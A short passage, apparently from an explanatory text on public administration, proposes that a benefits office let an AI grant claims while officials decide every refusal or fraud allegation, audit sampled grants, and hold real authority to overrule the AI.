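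A benefits office could instead let the AI grant claims and have an official decide every case where it would refuse a claim or allege fraud. If the AI would grant 8,000 of 10,000 claims, officials would decide the other 2,000 and could hear each claimant before anyone lost money. Wrongly granted claims would still cost the office money, so it would need to audit a sample of them. The officials would also need enough time and authority to overrule the AI, or claimants would blame them for results they could not change.
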